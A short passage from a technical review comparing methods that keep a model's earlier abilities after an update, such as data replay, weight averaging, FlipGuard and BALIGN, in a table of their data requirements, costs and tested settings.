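When the developer knows which decision is at risk, a narrower fix than the methods in the table can be enough. For example, a stop-gradient preserved Falcon Perception's ability to report that an object is absent. In the table, "Tested on" refers only to the studies described in this section.

| Method | Old data needed | Old model needed | Extra training or computation | What it protects | Tested on |
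|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying old data | Yes | No | More examples at each training step | Abilities that the replayed data covers | Language models |
| Weight averaging | No | Yes, its weights | No training, but several versions to test | General abilities, at some cost in reward | Language models |
| Focal distillation | No, but needs labels | Yes | Old model's outputs on the training images | Images the old model classified correctly | Image classifiers, without preferences |
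| Margin-preserving training | Yes, for the old classes | Yes | A second model trained on all classes | Old classes when the update adds new ones | Image classifiers, without preferences |
| FlipGuard | No | Yes | With PPO, an extra answer to generate and score | Answers that score worse after tuning | Language models |
| BALIGN | A sample of general text | Yes, to score the pairs | At most one pass over the pairs, then much less training | General abilities | Language models |
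| Imitation loss | No | Yes | Old model's outputs during tuning | The old model's behaviour on the tuning scenes | A driving planner, not a perception model |
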